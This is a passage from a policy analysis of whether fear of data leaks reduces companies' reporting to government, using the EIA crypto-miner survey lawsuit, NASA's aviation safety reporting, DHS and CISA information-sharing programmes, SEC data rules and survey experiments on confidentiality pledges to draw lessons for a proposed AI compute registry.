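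EIA offered much less confidentiality than BIS had offered the chipmakers. It promised to protect only respondents' contact details and any electricity bills they attached, and only as far as existing exemptions from freedom of information law allowed. It planned to publish most results as totals, but said it might release an individual facility's energy use and location where mining was highly concentrated in one grid operator's area.

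EIA would also share company-specific data with other federal agencies that requested it for official use, which could include regulation and law enforcement. Yet EIA told OMB that it anticipated "no questions of a sensitive nature".

EIA predicted in the second part of its *Supporting Statement* that companies with more than 90% of the mining capacity on its list would respond. The 25 largest companies held about 95% of that capacity, so EIA could have passed 90% even if the other 57 had all ignored it. An AI compute registry could have the same problem, covering nearly all the capacity on its list but missing most of the companies.

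EIA also had a list of companies to follow up with. It planned to email, telephone and write to those that didn't reply, warn them of sanctions and then contact the superiors of the person responsible. A large company, at least, would have found it difficult to ignore the survey unnoticed. A miner that didn't want to answer therefore had more reason to contest the survey publicly than a European data centre whose national authority didn't know it existed.

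### The miners go to court

The Texas Blockchain Council, a trade association, and Riot Platforms, which mines Bitcoin in Rockdale, Texas, sued on February 22, 2024, the day before the first survey answers were due. They argued in their complaint that the survey would harm miners by forcing them to divulge confidential and proprietary information "to EIA", as quoted in Blockworks' *Crypto miner ire over EIA survey bubbles over to the courtroom*. By their argument, disclosure to the agency was itself harmful.

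The council's president, Lee Bratcher, also objected to publication. In a statement printed by Disruption Banking (2024), he accused the government of "promising to publish" sensitive business information and of attacking a legitimate industry for political purposes. Bratcher exaggerated, since EIA had said only that it might publish data on individual sites in certain places, but he had grounds for concern. Senators led by Elizabeth Warren had urged EIA to collect the data, which helps explain why miners expected unfriendly readers in Washington.

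Some of the information was less secret than the miners implied. EIA had compiled its list of companies from online sources and business registrations, and it expected the largest miners to cooperate partly because they already described their operations on their websites and in presentations. Publishing the location of a well-known mine would have done little further harm. Competitors could gain more from the names of its energy suppliers, because the price of power explains much of the difference in profits between miners.

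Just before the hearing, EIA tried to calm the dispute with a declaration from its administrator that the agency wouldn't penalise anyone for failing to respond before March 25, and that it would lock away the answers it had received and not share them. Judge Alan Albright pointed out in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2024) that the declaration didn't bind the other defendants and that nobody could enforce it if the administrator changed his mind. This is the commitment problem in the model, and a judge is better placed than most filers to solve it. Albright made the agency's promise enforceable by turning it into an order not to share the data.

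To obtain this emergency order, the plaintiffs had to show that they would otherwise suffer harm that nobody could repair later. They claimed three kinds:

- the cost of complying, which they couldn't recover from the government
- a credible threat of prosecution if they didn't comply
- disclosure of proprietary information, which could reveal their business strategy

Albright accepted that the threat of enforcement remained, but put more weight on the cost of complying. EIA had estimated that the survey would take each company half an hour a month. The plaintiffs said they had already spent more than 40 hours on it, over 80 times as long. A first report takes longer than later ones, but not usually by that much, and Albright called the estimate "extremely inaccurate, if not grossly misleading". He listed disclosure among the harms but didn't analyse it separately, so the order leaves open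 whether giving secrets to a government agency is an irreparable harm.

### The procedural ground

The plaintiffs also had to show that they would probably win the case, and Albright decided this on procedural grounds. The Paperwork Reduction Act normally requires a federal agency to take public comments before it surveys companies. EIA had used an emergency exception, which applies when following the usual steps would probably cause public harm. Albright thought the facts fell far short of justifying the exception, and said that this finding alone was enough to meet the requirement.

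The miners stopped the survey, at least temporarily, with arguments that didn't depend on the data being valuable to anyone else. Their concern about secrecy may still have been sincere. Lawyers lead with whatever is easiest to prove, and the hours needed to complete a survey are easier to prove than what a competitor would gain from a list of energy suppliers.

BIS had also sought emergency clearance in 2021, for its chip survey. Borman (2021), in *Request for OMB Emergency Review and Approval of Information Collections*, made the request on the grounds that carmakers were closing plants and sending workers home. The chip shortage was a more obvious emergency than the growth of cryptocurrency mining. The chip survey was also voluntary, so companies that objected could leave questions unanswered instead of suing.

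Better security would probably not have prevented the lawsuit, because none of the miners' arguments described in the order concerned hackers. A promise of strict confidentiality would have addressed only one of the three harms the miners claimed, and Albright relied on the other two.

### Destroying the answers

EIA withdrew the survey on February 26, three days after the order, so no company had to respond any longer. In the *Notice of Agreement* (2024), which the parties filed on March 1, EIA agreed to destroy all the answers it had received and any that arrived later, and to keep them confidential until then. It also agreed to take comments for 60 days on any new proposal. The government paid the plaintiffs $2,199.45 in fees and costs and admitted no wrongdoing. The plaintiffs kept the right to challenge a future survey.

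The agreement doesn't require an outside check that the data is gone, though either side could return to court if it believed the other had broken the terms. Companies that had filed on time regained some confidentiality for their data only because others had refused to file, so next time they might wait to see whether anyone sues.

By the end, none of the 82 companies had to file. The plaintiffs withheld their answers openly and with a court's permission, which is very different from quietly leaving a site off a form. They mainly feared the government and the public, though competitors would likely have benefited if the data had been published. According to Utility Dive, EIA later planned to publish a new proposal and take comments on it before surveying miners again.

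### From miners to data centres

EIA had already tried to measure data centres' energy use by including them in its survey of commercial buildings. It told OMB that asking the facilities to volunteer data had been "an ineffective survey approach", and used this experience in designing the mandatory survey of miners. It didn't say how many data centres had responded or why others hadn't, so the failure could reflect secrecy, lack of data or indifference. Commerce had done much better with a voluntary request, but Raimondo had called the chief executives herself and was able to threaten them.

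The law behind the cryptocurrency survey requires owners and operators of businesses, not only miners, to report energy supply and consumption data to EIA, so the agency could also make a survey of data centres mandatory. The settlement covers only cryptocurrency mining, but the lawsuit gives EIA a strong reason to follow the ordinary procedure and estimate the workload more carefully.

Confidentiality would be harder to settle. If EIA offered data centre owners the same terms it offered miners, the owners would have less protection than BIS gives companies in its mandatory surveys. Their site-level figures could become public, and other agencies could use them for enforcement. An AI company could object, as DIGITALEUROPE did, that electricity figures reveal a site's computing capacity.

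Journalists asked Texas's Public Utility Commission for information about cryptocurrency mines, and the commission resisted on security grounds. The state attorney general's office ruled in May 2025 that the commission had "failed to demonstrate" that the information would expose particular weaknesses to terrorists. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that the commission then sued to keep the information secret.

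The ruling suggests that an agency may not be able to keep a record secret just by citing security in general terms, and that it has to explain what an attacker could do with the record. A company that files with a state agency also depends on that agency to defend the secrecy of the filing, which the Texas agency was willing to do in court.

### Filings that outsiders never see

These cases are public because the companies had reasons to disclose them. The miners needed a court ruling, and TSMC and Samsung announced what they had left out so that their customers would know they hadn't been named. A company that describes its security vaguely has no reason to tell anyone. The known cases therefore overrepresent open refusals and disputes about customers, and probably underrepresent vague answers about security.

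Even in the chip survey, which the press covered widely, little is known about most of the filings. Raimondo wouldn't name the companies whose answers fell short. Anyone in the supply chain could respond, so the 150 responses can't be turned into a response rate. A newspaper revealed that Samsung had left out its stock levels, but similar omissions by less famous companies may never have become public.

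Neither case involved an AI compute registry, so neither is evidence of underreporting to one. The nearest comparison is BIS's mandatory survey of AI companies, which went out the day OMB approved the cryptocurrency survey. The miners' objections are in a public court file, but if an AI company sent BIS a partial answer, the public would probably find out only if somebody leaked it or the government went to court for the rest.

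## Reporting programmes that promised protection

If fear of leaks keeps people from reporting, they should report more once a government protects their records better. A few American programmes come close to testing this, because officials strengthened the protection and someone counted the reports. Pilots filed the reports in the oldest programme, and they feared their own regulator.

### Pilots and the Federal Aviation Administration

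The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the rules for American pilots and punishes those who break them. In April 1975 it began collecting reports of unsafe conditions and practices, after investigators of a December 1974 airliner crash recommended such a system. It offered immunity to people who reported, whereas its earlier immunity programmes had covered only near midair collisions, according to an FAA chronology entry reprinted in Get the Flick's blog post *FAA History Lesson* (2007). The entry also records that the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, was sceptical and wanted a third party to process the reports and protect their confidentiality.

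The union was right about its members. According to Aero Crew News' *NASA's ASRS*, pilots overwhelmingly kept quiet despite the FAA's repeated promises not to punish them, because reporting to the FAA felt like confessing to the police.

A year later the FAA gave the job to NASA, which does aviation research but has no power to discipline pilots. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1976), a circular dated March 31, announced that NASA would start receiving and analysing the reports on April 15. NASA also took over removing details that could identify people, according to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. The FAA says that under the current rules it may not ask for information that would reveal who was involved, and NASA may not release it.

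The number of reports rose from about 3,000 a year to 32,000 over two decades, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). The handover can't explain the whole increase, since airlines also flew far more by the 1990s and pilots had had years to learn from colleagues that reporting was safe.

The FAA offered pilots immunity in 1975, but few reported. Immunity seems to have worked much better once the reports went to NASA, which couldn't punish anyone. But it probably still accounts for many of the reports. A pilot has to file within 10 days of an incident to qualify, so one who suspects that a controller noticed a mistake has a good reason to file quickly. Without immunity, reporting to NASA would have been safe, but pilots would have had little to gain from it. Counting reports from people who only witnessed an incident would be one way to estimate how much immunity matters,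 since witnesses have no penalty to avoid.

NASA's role solved the commitment problem unusually well. Pilots didn't have to trust NASA not to punish them, because it had no power to. A compute registry could copy this by giving the filings to an agency other than BIS, which also runs export controls. NASA's practice of removing names would be harder to copy. A lesson about a confusing runway sign doesn't depend on who misread it, but a registry would be of little use if it didn't record who owned each cluster. Pilots also feared that their reports would be used against them, not that they would be stolen, so their experience is almost no guide to the risk from hackers.

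### Protected files that few companies sent

Congress passed the Critical Infrastructure Information Act in 2002 to persuade the owners of power grids, banks, chemical plants and other essential facilities to tell the government about their weaknesses. Companies could volunteer vulnerability assessments and descriptions of their security to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which in February 2004 opened an office to receive them. The law exempts these files from federal, state and local disclosure rules and limits their use in civil lawsuits. A federal employee who knowingly discloses a file improperly can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year.

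The programme also made security commitments, which are described in *Information Sharing* (2006), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress. DHS encrypted electronic submissions in transit, kept them in a stand-alone database at a secure location, and trained officials before letting them read the submissions. CCIA and SIIA asked BIS for much the same protections in 2024.

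By January 2006, after almost two years, the office had received only 289 submissions from companies and accepted 266 of them as protected. It had trained about 750 officials to handle the submissions and distributed about 4,000 brochures.

GAO found that potential filers feared theft, publication and reuse. They worried that DHS would protect the information inadequately or release it by accident, or that officials would use it in later legal or regulatory action. Several features of the programme made the promise less convincing:

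- DHS decided which federal officials could see a submission, and the company had no veto.
- The criminal penalties did not apply to contractors or state officials.
- No court had tested the law.
- DHS had missed three deadlines for its final rule, so companies couldn't be sure which protections would last.

Companies also had reasons besides fear not to file. DHS hadn't specified what information it needed or how it would use it, and it had issued no warnings based on the submissions. It was asking companies to accept a definite risk without a clear benefit. The programme was voluntary and carried no fines for ignoring it, so a company that expected to gain nothing from filing had reason to stay away even if it thought a leak very unlikely. The low number of submissions therefore doesn't show that companies were very afraid.

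GAO spoke to trade associations, including the American Chemistry Council and the Edison Electric Institute, and their complaints have some of the same weaknesses as comment letters. But their members could ignore this programme without giving a reason, so they needed an excuse less than companies opposing a mandatory rule did.

In two cases the legal protection seems to have changed what people told the government. DHS cybersecurity officials told GAO that some infrastructure owners had provided important information about a cyber incident that they would not have shared without the law's protections. In the other case, a state refused to give the Federal Emergency Management Agency information unless the agency could protect it. The agency asked the state to submit it through the DHS programme, and later used it to develop advice on dam security. The second case is better evidence, because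 the state set its terms in advance and submitted the information once the agency met them. However, a state government doesn't have competitors, so its behaviour may not show how companies would respond.

DHS also turned away some people who were willing to file. Only DHS could receive a protected submission, so a defence contractor couldn't give one to the Department of Defense, even if the two had worked together for years. The programme's manager thought it was too early to let other agencies accept submissions, since one improper release would undermine the effort to build trust. That worry was reasonable, but the restriction meant that companies had to send their secrets to officials they didn't know.

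In 2007, GAO testified that distrust of DHS and fear of release were recurring barriers. In 2010, GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* found that some companies still withheld proprietary information because they feared public disclosure and lost market share, even though Congress had exempted protected submissions from public disclosure in 2002. The companies may not have known about the exemption, may not have trusted it, or may have had other reasons they preferred not to give.

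### Automated Indicator Sharing

CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing, which began in 2016 under a 2015 law, involves less sensitive information. Members exchange technical signs of cyberattacks, such as a malicious internet address or the sender of a phishing email. If companies share these indicators properly, the law protects them from lawsuits and freedom of information requests. The numbers below come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the inspector general of DHS, CISA's parent department.

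| Year | Federal members | Other members | Indicators shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 |

The indicator counts are rough. DHS OIG (2022) tried to validate CISA's figures for 2019 and 2020 but couldn't, because the documents it received were contradictory and incomplete.

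Nearly all members joined to read what others sent, so membership is a poor measure of reporting here. DHS OIG's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020) found that only 2 of 188 members shared any indicators with CISA in 2017, and only 9 of 252 did in 2018. The auditors blamed this shortage of contributors for the poor quality of the information. Eleven of the 17 members they asked said the indicators lacked the context needed to act on them.

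Some members struggled to take part. They had incompatible file formats, or wanted training in using the indicators and sending information back. CISA had no dedicated staff for the system in 2017 and 2018, and by the second year its manager spent only a fifth of her time on it. These problems could explain much of why members shared so little, even if none of them feared leaks.

A later inspector general's report, from 2024, did mention a security concern. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report* recounts that indicator sharing fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because a key federal agency stopped contributing. The agency, which had been supplying about 9 million indicators, had "unspecified security concerns" about transferring information from its system to CISA's. The inspector general didn't identify the agency, and CISA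 didn't answer The Record's questions about its reasons. A federal agency may well know more than most companies about the security of government computers, so its departure was hardly reassuring. But The Record mentions no company that left for the same reason.

The inspector general attributed the loss of members partly to CISA's lack of a recruitment strategy. CISA had also stopped promoting the system in May 2022, without explanation. But membership had halved in 2021, so the pause can't explain the largest fall. The pause and the loss of the main supplier, which left much less to read, may both have contributed to later falls.

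The recovery in 2024 came mostly from one private cybersecurity platform, which added more than 4 million indicators to each of two collections. Without it, the total would have been at most about 2.3 million. The platform joined in March 2024, the month news broke of the intrusion into CISA's system for chemical plants. Non-federal membership rose from 71 to 87 over the year, so the intrusion evidently didn't cause a general withdrawal from CISA. But these indicators mostly describe attackers, and a company would mind their theft much less than the theft of a plan of its own defences.

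For their 2025 report, the auditors asked 135 members for their views and received 10 replies, all from private organisations. The members they interviewed found the system useful. Little is known about why others left.

### Financial regulators that chose to collect less

Companies can't opt out of a mandatory programme, but they can use the risk of a breach to persuade the regulator to ask for less data. On September 20, 2017, Jay Clayton, then chairman of the SEC, the US securities regulator, announced that someone had broken into EDGAR, the agency's electronic filing system, in 2016. The intruder had used a software flaw in the part that handles test filings.

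Investment funds were about to start sending EDGAR a new monthly report, Form N-PORT, listing everything in their portfolios. The SEC planned to publish only every third report. Somebody who stole the others could learn what a large fund was buying and buy it first, raising the price the fund had to pay. The Investment Company Institute, the funds' trade association, asked the SEC to delay the form by a year and collect it quarterly. According to Dechert's *SEC Announces Delay in Form N-PORT Filing Requirements* (2017), the institute warned that a breach would cause "irreparable harm".

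In December 2017, the SEC agreed to delay Form N-PORT filings by nine months (*Investment Company Reporting Modernization*, 2017). Fund groups with at least $1 billion in assets would start filing by April 30, 2019, and smaller ones a year later, according to JD Supra's *SEC Postpones Date for Filing Form N-PORT*. Seward & Kissel's *SEC Modifies Approach to Form N-PORT Filing Requirements* (2017) explains that until then, the larger groups had to compile the same information and keep it in their own records, where SEC examiners could inspect it. The SEC could still see the portfolios, but a hacker would have had to breach each fund group separately to get them all.

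Data security was only one of the SEC's reasons for the delay. The SEC was also improving EDGAR and worried that the changes could prevent the system from accepting the new forms on time during busy periods, according to National Law Review's *SEC Delays Form N-PORT EDGAR Filing Requirement Nine Months*.

In February 2019 the SEC changed the timetable again. Funds had been due to file each report within 30 days of the end of the month. The new rule let them file all three months' reports 60 days after the end of the quarter, as Deloitte's *SEC Updates Timing Requirements for Form N-PORT* (2019) describes. The first month's portfolio would then be about 120 days old when it reached the SEC, so a thief could do less with it. Most of the third month's report would become public as soon as the fund filed it, so it would contain little confidential information to steal. Shearman & Sterling's *SEC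 Modifies Form N PORT Filing Timeline* (2019) points out that the public would still see as much as before.

The funds therefore got most of what they had asked for. This shows that the argument about breaches persuaded the regulator, but not that the funds, which had to file either way, would have sent worse reports if the regulator had refused.

The SEC made a larger concession over the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders and trades that lets regulators reconstruct market activity across all American stock exchanges. In 2012 it told the exchanges to build the database, and in 2016 it approved their plan. Brokers were to report each customer's name, address, date of birth and Social Security number (a national identifier that fraudsters can use to impersonate people). Market participants objected to the amount of personal data.

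In March 2020 the SEC let the exchanges leave out Social Security numbers, account numbers and full dates of birth. Regulators still needed to recognise an investor who traded through several brokers, so the exchanges used a code instead:

1. The broker converts the customer's Social Security number into an interim code.
2. It sends this code to a separate subsystem, apart from the customer's other details.
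3. The subsystem converts it again, into a customer identifier that the broker never sees.
4. Regulators use that identifier to find the customer's orders at every broker.

The Social Security number itself never enters the database. The remaining personal details were the customer's name, address and year of birth, which the SEC compared to the contents of a phone book.

The SEC (2025) removed those as well on February 10, 2025. It said that increasingly sophisticated criminals might use a person's name, address and recent trades to impersonate them and get into their account. A regulator who wants to identify the person behind an identifier now has to ask the broker. The SEC acknowledged that this would make investigations less efficient, and that somebody investigating a named person might have to contact every broker. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, had proposed a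 similar request system in 2021. SIFMA (2025) welcomed the decision and said it had been raising its concerns for a decade.

The SEC's order doesn't mention any theft from the audit trail, so the possibility of a breach was enough. The SEC's leadership had also changed three weeks earlier with the new administration, which may help explain why the agency weighed the costs and benefits differently.

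BIS could use a similar code to deal with the problem of a developer splitting one training run among several cloud providers, which Feldgoise and Dohmen identified. If each provider reported a coded customer identifier, officials could see that the same customer was using all of them without having to store its name. But companies have no worldwide equivalent of a Social Security number, and a developer could rent from each provider through a different subsidiary.

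### Chemical plants and drug laboratories

Arms control treaties can expose companies' secrets to foreigners as well as to their own government. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, requires member states to declare civilian plants that make or use certain chemicals and let international inspectors visit some of them. Its Confidentiality Annex restricts what inspectors may collect and who may read it, and provides for a commission to settle disputes over leaks. It also states that the inspectors' organisation is not liable if its staff break the rules, so a company that lost a secret couldn't count on compensation.

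The American chemical industry supported the treaty anyway. Its main trade association advised the negotiators, helped to test the inspection procedures and lobbied the Senate, which approved ratification in April 1997. The confidentiality rules made this easier, but the industry also had a strong interest in protecting its exports. The convention restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that haven't joined, so American companies would have lost exports if the Senate had voted no.

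The United States still submitted its industrial declarations late, in 2000, because Congress didn't pass the necessary law until October 1998 and officials then had to write the regulations. A count of declarations in 1999 would have made it look as if many American companies were refusing to report, even though they had campaigned for the treaty.

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without inspections. Between 1995 and 2001 its members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to laboratories and factories. The association representing large American drug companies opposed routine visits, saying they would endanger trade secrets. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001 because it feared for those trade secrets and its own biodefence secrets, and doubted that visits would catch cheats.

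The difference in what an inspector could take away is a better explanation than the promise of secrecy for why one industry was in favour and the other against, since the draft protocol contained confidentiality rules too. An inspector can check that a chemical plant isn't making a banned substance without learning much about how it makes its legal ones. But a swab from a drug company's fermenter might pick up a few living cells of a valuable strain, which a competitor could grow. The drug companies also had no trade restrictions to fear if the protocol failed.

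A compute registry that records only location and power is more like the chemical case. One that collects descriptions of how a company guards its model weights is more like the biological case, because a single document could do lasting damage. This comparison covers the positions the industries took, not what they reported. The protocol never took effect, so nobody knows how drug companies would have responded to it.

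### From voluntary programmes to a mandatory registry

Reporting grew most where an agency without enforcement powers held the records and people gained something by filing. DHS received few files despite its secrecy rules and secure storage, but companies had little to gain by sending them. The programmes suggest that protection helps most when filers already have a reason to report. A mandatory registry would give them one through penalties and official goodwill.

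The results of a voluntary programme can also make protection look less useful than it would be in a mandatory one. In the invented example, halving the yearly chance of a leak still leaves an expected loss well above the goodwill at stake, so the company would refuse to volunteer either way. An observer would conclude that better security made no difference. Under a mandatory rule with a penalty of $60 million, the same improvement would move the company from underreporting to reporting fully.

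Low participation in voluntary programmes is therefore a poor guide to whether the owner of a well-known cluster would file with BIS. It better predicts how fully companies would answer questions about their defences, because anything they reveal beyond the minimum is close to voluntary.

DHS could also collect the most sensitive part of the filing instead of BIS. The 2002 law doesn't protect information that a company has to report under another law, so it wouldn't cover compulsory answers to BIS. But BIS could require only the location and power of each cluster and let companies volunteer their security plans to DHS, in which case the 2002 law would protect the plans. If companies responded as they did between 2004 and 2006, DHS would receive very few plans.

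## Experiments on confidentiality promises

The American reporting programmes changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the reporting was due to the protection they offered. An experiment can isolate the effect of a promise by randomly giving people different promises and comparing what they disclose. Survey researchers have run such experiments since the 1970s. Most of their participants were members of the public answering voluntary surveys, and they had much less at stake than the owner of a large cluster would.

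### Sensitive and ordinary questions

*Confidentiality assurances and response*, a 1995 review by Singer, Von Thurn and Miller, statistically combined the results of earlier experiments. It found no support for the claim that stronger assurances improve response in general. Assurances did improve response when a survey asked for sensitive information. This effect was small but statistically significant, and it remained when the reviewers controlled for other factors.

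In an early experiment, Singer gave people different assurances before an interview. The assurances didn't significantly change how many people agreed to take part. But people promised absolute confidentiality skipped fewer of the questions that others tended to skip, which were all about behaviour rather than attitudes. The promise had no large or consistent effect on the quality of the answers.

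The promise therefore affected individual answers more than participation, which is consistent with the model's prediction that better protection would mainly improve a company's answers about its defences.

### When a promise causes alarm

Confidentiality promises can also backfire. *Der Einfluß von Datenschutzzusagen auf die Teilnahmebereitschaft an Umfragen* (Hippler, Schwarz and Singer, 1990) describes three experiments in West Germany, where arguments over the 1987 census had made people more aware of data protection. In one, the researchers wrote to 198 randomly chosen voters in the town of Viernheim about a survey called "Citizen 1988". Half the letters included a detailed confidentiality statement and a data protection leaflet.

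Of the people the researchers could reach, 41.9% agreed to take part if their letter didn't mention confidentiality, but only 22.2% if it came with the leaflet. Each group had just over 60 people, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 36 percentage points.

People who refused cited data protection about equally often whether or not they had received the leaflet. The leaflet seems to have discouraged people without changing the reasons they gave, which is another sign that stated reasons are a poor guide to why people withhold information.

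The other two experiments took place in a university canteen. In the first, with 159 students, willingness to take part fell as the promise became more elaborate. In the second, 48 students said what they expected from a proposed survey. Those who had the leaflet expected more personal and more threatening questions, and thought their data was more likely to fall into the wrong hands. A single sentence promising anonymity did not have this effect.

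Hippler and colleagues explained that people assume a researcher has a reason for everything he tells them. If a survey about student life comes with a legal leaflet, they infer that its questions are more delicate than they look. According to *A Proposed Model for Tailoring Confidentiality Information* (Edgar, Ridolfo and colleagues, 2018), the same three researchers put forward this theory in English in 1992. The theory is compatible with the 1995 review, because someone who already knows that a topic is sensitive learns nothing alarming from a promise. Hippler and colleagues expected a credible promise to help in that case, but not to remove every objection, since even perfect secrecy doesn't make an embarrassing question pleasant to answer.

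### A law that changed the wording

Those experiments mostly tested promises about what researchers would do with the answers, not how they would keep hackers out. The closest test of security wording followed the Cybersecurity Enhancement Act of 2015, which required civilian federal agencies to install Einstein, a system the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) uses to detect and block intrusions. Statistical agencies had promised that only their own employees and sworn agents would see identifiable answers. The National Center for Education Statistics (2016) warned that the law potentially compromised this promise, because DHS might now see the data.

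The agencies had to revise their pledges, and they tested drafts first. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, for example, added a sentence saying that federal systems are protected through "cybersecurity screening of transmitted data". Sentences like this one promised protection from hackers but also suggested that another agency could look at the answers. Some respondents might welcome the protection but dislike the possible access, so a test may find no overall effect because two opposite effects cancel out.

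*In an Era of Enhanced Cybersecurity* (2022) reports an experiment on the wording of a confidentiality pledge in a real survey with a sample of 4,122 public school principals. One version of the pledge named DHS, another referred to "Federal employees and contractors", and a third cited only the law. Half of the pledges also mentioned the penalties for employees who wilfully disclose answers. Response rates did not differ significantly between any of the versions.

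The experiment rules out a large effect but not a small one. If the three groups were equal in size and about half the principals responded, the experiment would probably have missed a difference of less than four percentage points. The result for penalties is relevant to BIS, whose main promise to companies was also a criminal penalty for wilful disclosure. But few of a principal's answers would be worth stealing, so a penalty for stealing or leaking them may not have seemed important.

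Kaplan and Edgar (2020), in *Multi-mode question pretesting*, ran two online experiments with paid participants. In the first, 1,128 people started a survey after reading either the old pledge or the new one. The version they read had no detectable effect on how many finished, and over 98% of participants answered each question under both versions. These participants may have been unusually cooperative, since federal surveys normally get many more blanks on questions about income.

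In the second experiment, Kaplan and Edgar asked 610 people to answer honestly and to skip any question they preferred not to answer. A week later, 463 of them returned for another survey. The pledge didn't affect who returned or how many questions people left blank overall, but people seemed less likely to report their household income, a sensitive question, under the new pledge. The odds of reporting it were 1.7 times lower, so if 90% of people would have answered under the old pledge, about 84% would have under the new one. This could be due to chance, because Kaplan and Edgar tested several questions and found a difference on only this one.

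Half of the participants in the second experiment completed a questionnaire about their privacy concerns before reading the pledge, and the other half afterwards. Those who completed it before were less likely to report their income. As in Viernheim, drawing attention to confidentiality seems to have made people more cautious.

Many people may barely notice what a pledge says. Kaplan and Edgar's participants spent about half a minute on the page with the pledge and a week later could list only about three words from it. In *The Fine Print*, Bucks and Couper compared longer and shorter privacy statements in a mail survey and found no difference in response, even to sensitive questions.

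Dillman, Singer and Clark sent census forms to 30,000 American households with different confidentiality assurances and different appeals to respond. Return rates did not differ significantly between two assurances, but a notice that the law required a response increased returns, even when it appeared only on the envelope.

### Businesses and farmers

Businesses didn't take part in these randomised tests, but federal agencies interviewed some about the new pledges. The interviewers asked people how they understood each draft pledge and whether it would affect their decision to answer. Edgar and colleagues describe 151 such interviews by six agencies, about half of them with businesses, energy companies or farms. Interviews can show what people worry about, but they don't reliably measure how many would refuse a real survey.

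*Revisions to the NASS Confidentiality Pledge* (Ridolfo, 2019) reported on 30 farm and ranch operators who compared the Department of Agriculture's existing pledge with two revisions. Both revisions mentioned cybersecurity, but only one named the Department of Homeland Security.

| Pledge | Positive reaction | Negative reaction | Mixed or no reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing pledge | 29 | 1 | 0 |
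| Revision naming DHS | 12 | 17 | 1 |
| Revision not naming DHS | 19 | 8 | 3 |

Some of the farmers thought involving another organisation created more opportunities for a breach. The mention of DHS contractors reminded some of Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked classified documents from the National Security Agency. The sentence about DHS was meant to calm fears of theft, but it made others worry that the department would search their answers for crimes, such as hiring illegal immigrants or stockpiling ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can be used in bombs.

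Two farmers said they would refuse a survey that used the DHS version, and one said the same of the other revision. Many also disliked a sentence about how the agency might use information to deal with a cybersecurity incident. Some took it as a warning that a breach would happen, and one called it a "cop out". Ridolfo recommended a short pledge in plain language, with the details of DHS's role on a web page.

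Energy companies were less worried. *Applying A Responsive Design Approach For Drafting A Pledge To Protect Information* (Bournazian, 2019) reported on 25 people who had answered surveys for the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), which later tried to survey cryptocurrency miners. Six had concerns about the new pledge. Three asked whether Department of Homeland Security (DHS) employees would face the same penalties as EIA employees, two objected to DHS seeing their data, and one doubted that EIA could protect the data.

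When interviewers asked what would increase their trust in EIA's ability to protect their information, 40% of the energy respondents wanted more explanation of the safeguards and penalties. Another 8% wanted more competent cybersecurity staff, and 48% didn't suggest any action. Only 8% took the existing pledge to mean that EIA would use their answers solely for statistics, although the law behind the pledge requires this.

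EIA can make its surveys mandatory, and most get response rates of 90% to 100%, according to Bournazian. Yet it applies this strict confidentiality law to only 20% of the survey data it collects, so energy companies evidently submit a lot of data without the strongest available confidentiality promise. But response rates don't show whether the answers are complete, and the agency may reserve the strict law for the most sensitive data.

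Across the six agencies, extra detail about security reassured some people and alarmed others. One respondent had no concerns until he learned that DHS would monitor the systems, and then concluded that the statistical agency must lack "the capabilities to protect our data". Edgar and colleagues suggested giving everyone a short statement and offering more detail only to those who express concern. They recommended a field experiment to test this approach.

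### Risk, harm and news of breaches

*Experimental Studies of Disclosure Risk, Disclosure Harm, Topic Sensitivity, and Survey Participation* (Couper, Singer and colleagues, 2010) reports two studies of how people respond when told directly about the danger of a leak. The first asked people whether they would join various hypothetical surveys, and the second measured actual participation in a mail survey. Information about the risk of disclosure alone made no significant difference in either study, but spelling out the possible harm did. In the model's terms, people reacted more to L, the loss from a leak, than to q, the chance of one. An agency that vividly describes a potential breach to explain its precautions could therefore discourage the people it wants to reassure.

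None of these experiments compared people who had just read about a real breach with people who hadn't, so they can't show how many chemical plants the CISA intrusion would have deterred. In the interviews about the new pledges, one person doubted that DHS would do a good job because government bodies kept losing passwords by the million. Another respondent's organisation had suffered a leak two years earlier, but he accepted hacking as a drawback of sending information efficiently, and a fuller explanation of the new law settled his concerns. Judging by these two interviews, news of a breach probably makes a promise less believable without always stopping people from filing.

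Earlier research with the public found more concern about officials than about hackers. *Privacy and Confidentiality Research and the U.S. Census Bureau* (Mayer, 2002) compiled focus groups and similar studies from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s. Fear that agencies would share information with each other came up repeatedly, but only one of the studies noted a belief that information in computers wasn't secure. Most of this research predates widespread use of the internet, so people today may well worry more about hacking.

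### Applying the results to 15 companies

These findings apply to a compute registry only by inference, because none of the participants resembled a cloud company with a legal department. Such a company already knows that its security plans are sensitive, so a detailed promise is unlikely to alarm it as the leaflet alarmed people in Viernheim. The company is also unlikely to forget the promise within a week. Its lawyers would read the statute behind the promise and might negotiate the terms before the company filed anything.

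The wording of a promise should therefore matter less to these companies than its legal effect. Adding a sentence about cybersecurity to the front of the form would change little if the agency's duties stayed the same. Extending the penalties for disclosure to contractors and other agencies could matter more. The three energy respondents who asked about penalties for DHS employees had raised a similar point.

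Companies should also respond more to protection they can verify, such as an outside audit. The experiments' weak results are not evidence against this, because participants only received statements they couldn't check. But an audit could reveal that the agency's storage is less secure than the company had assumed, and an honest agency would then receive less information until it fixed the problem.

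The census result on mandatory response probably applies only partly to companies. A company's lawyers would know that a filing is compulsory without a notice on the envelope, but the penalty and the chance of detection would still matter to them.

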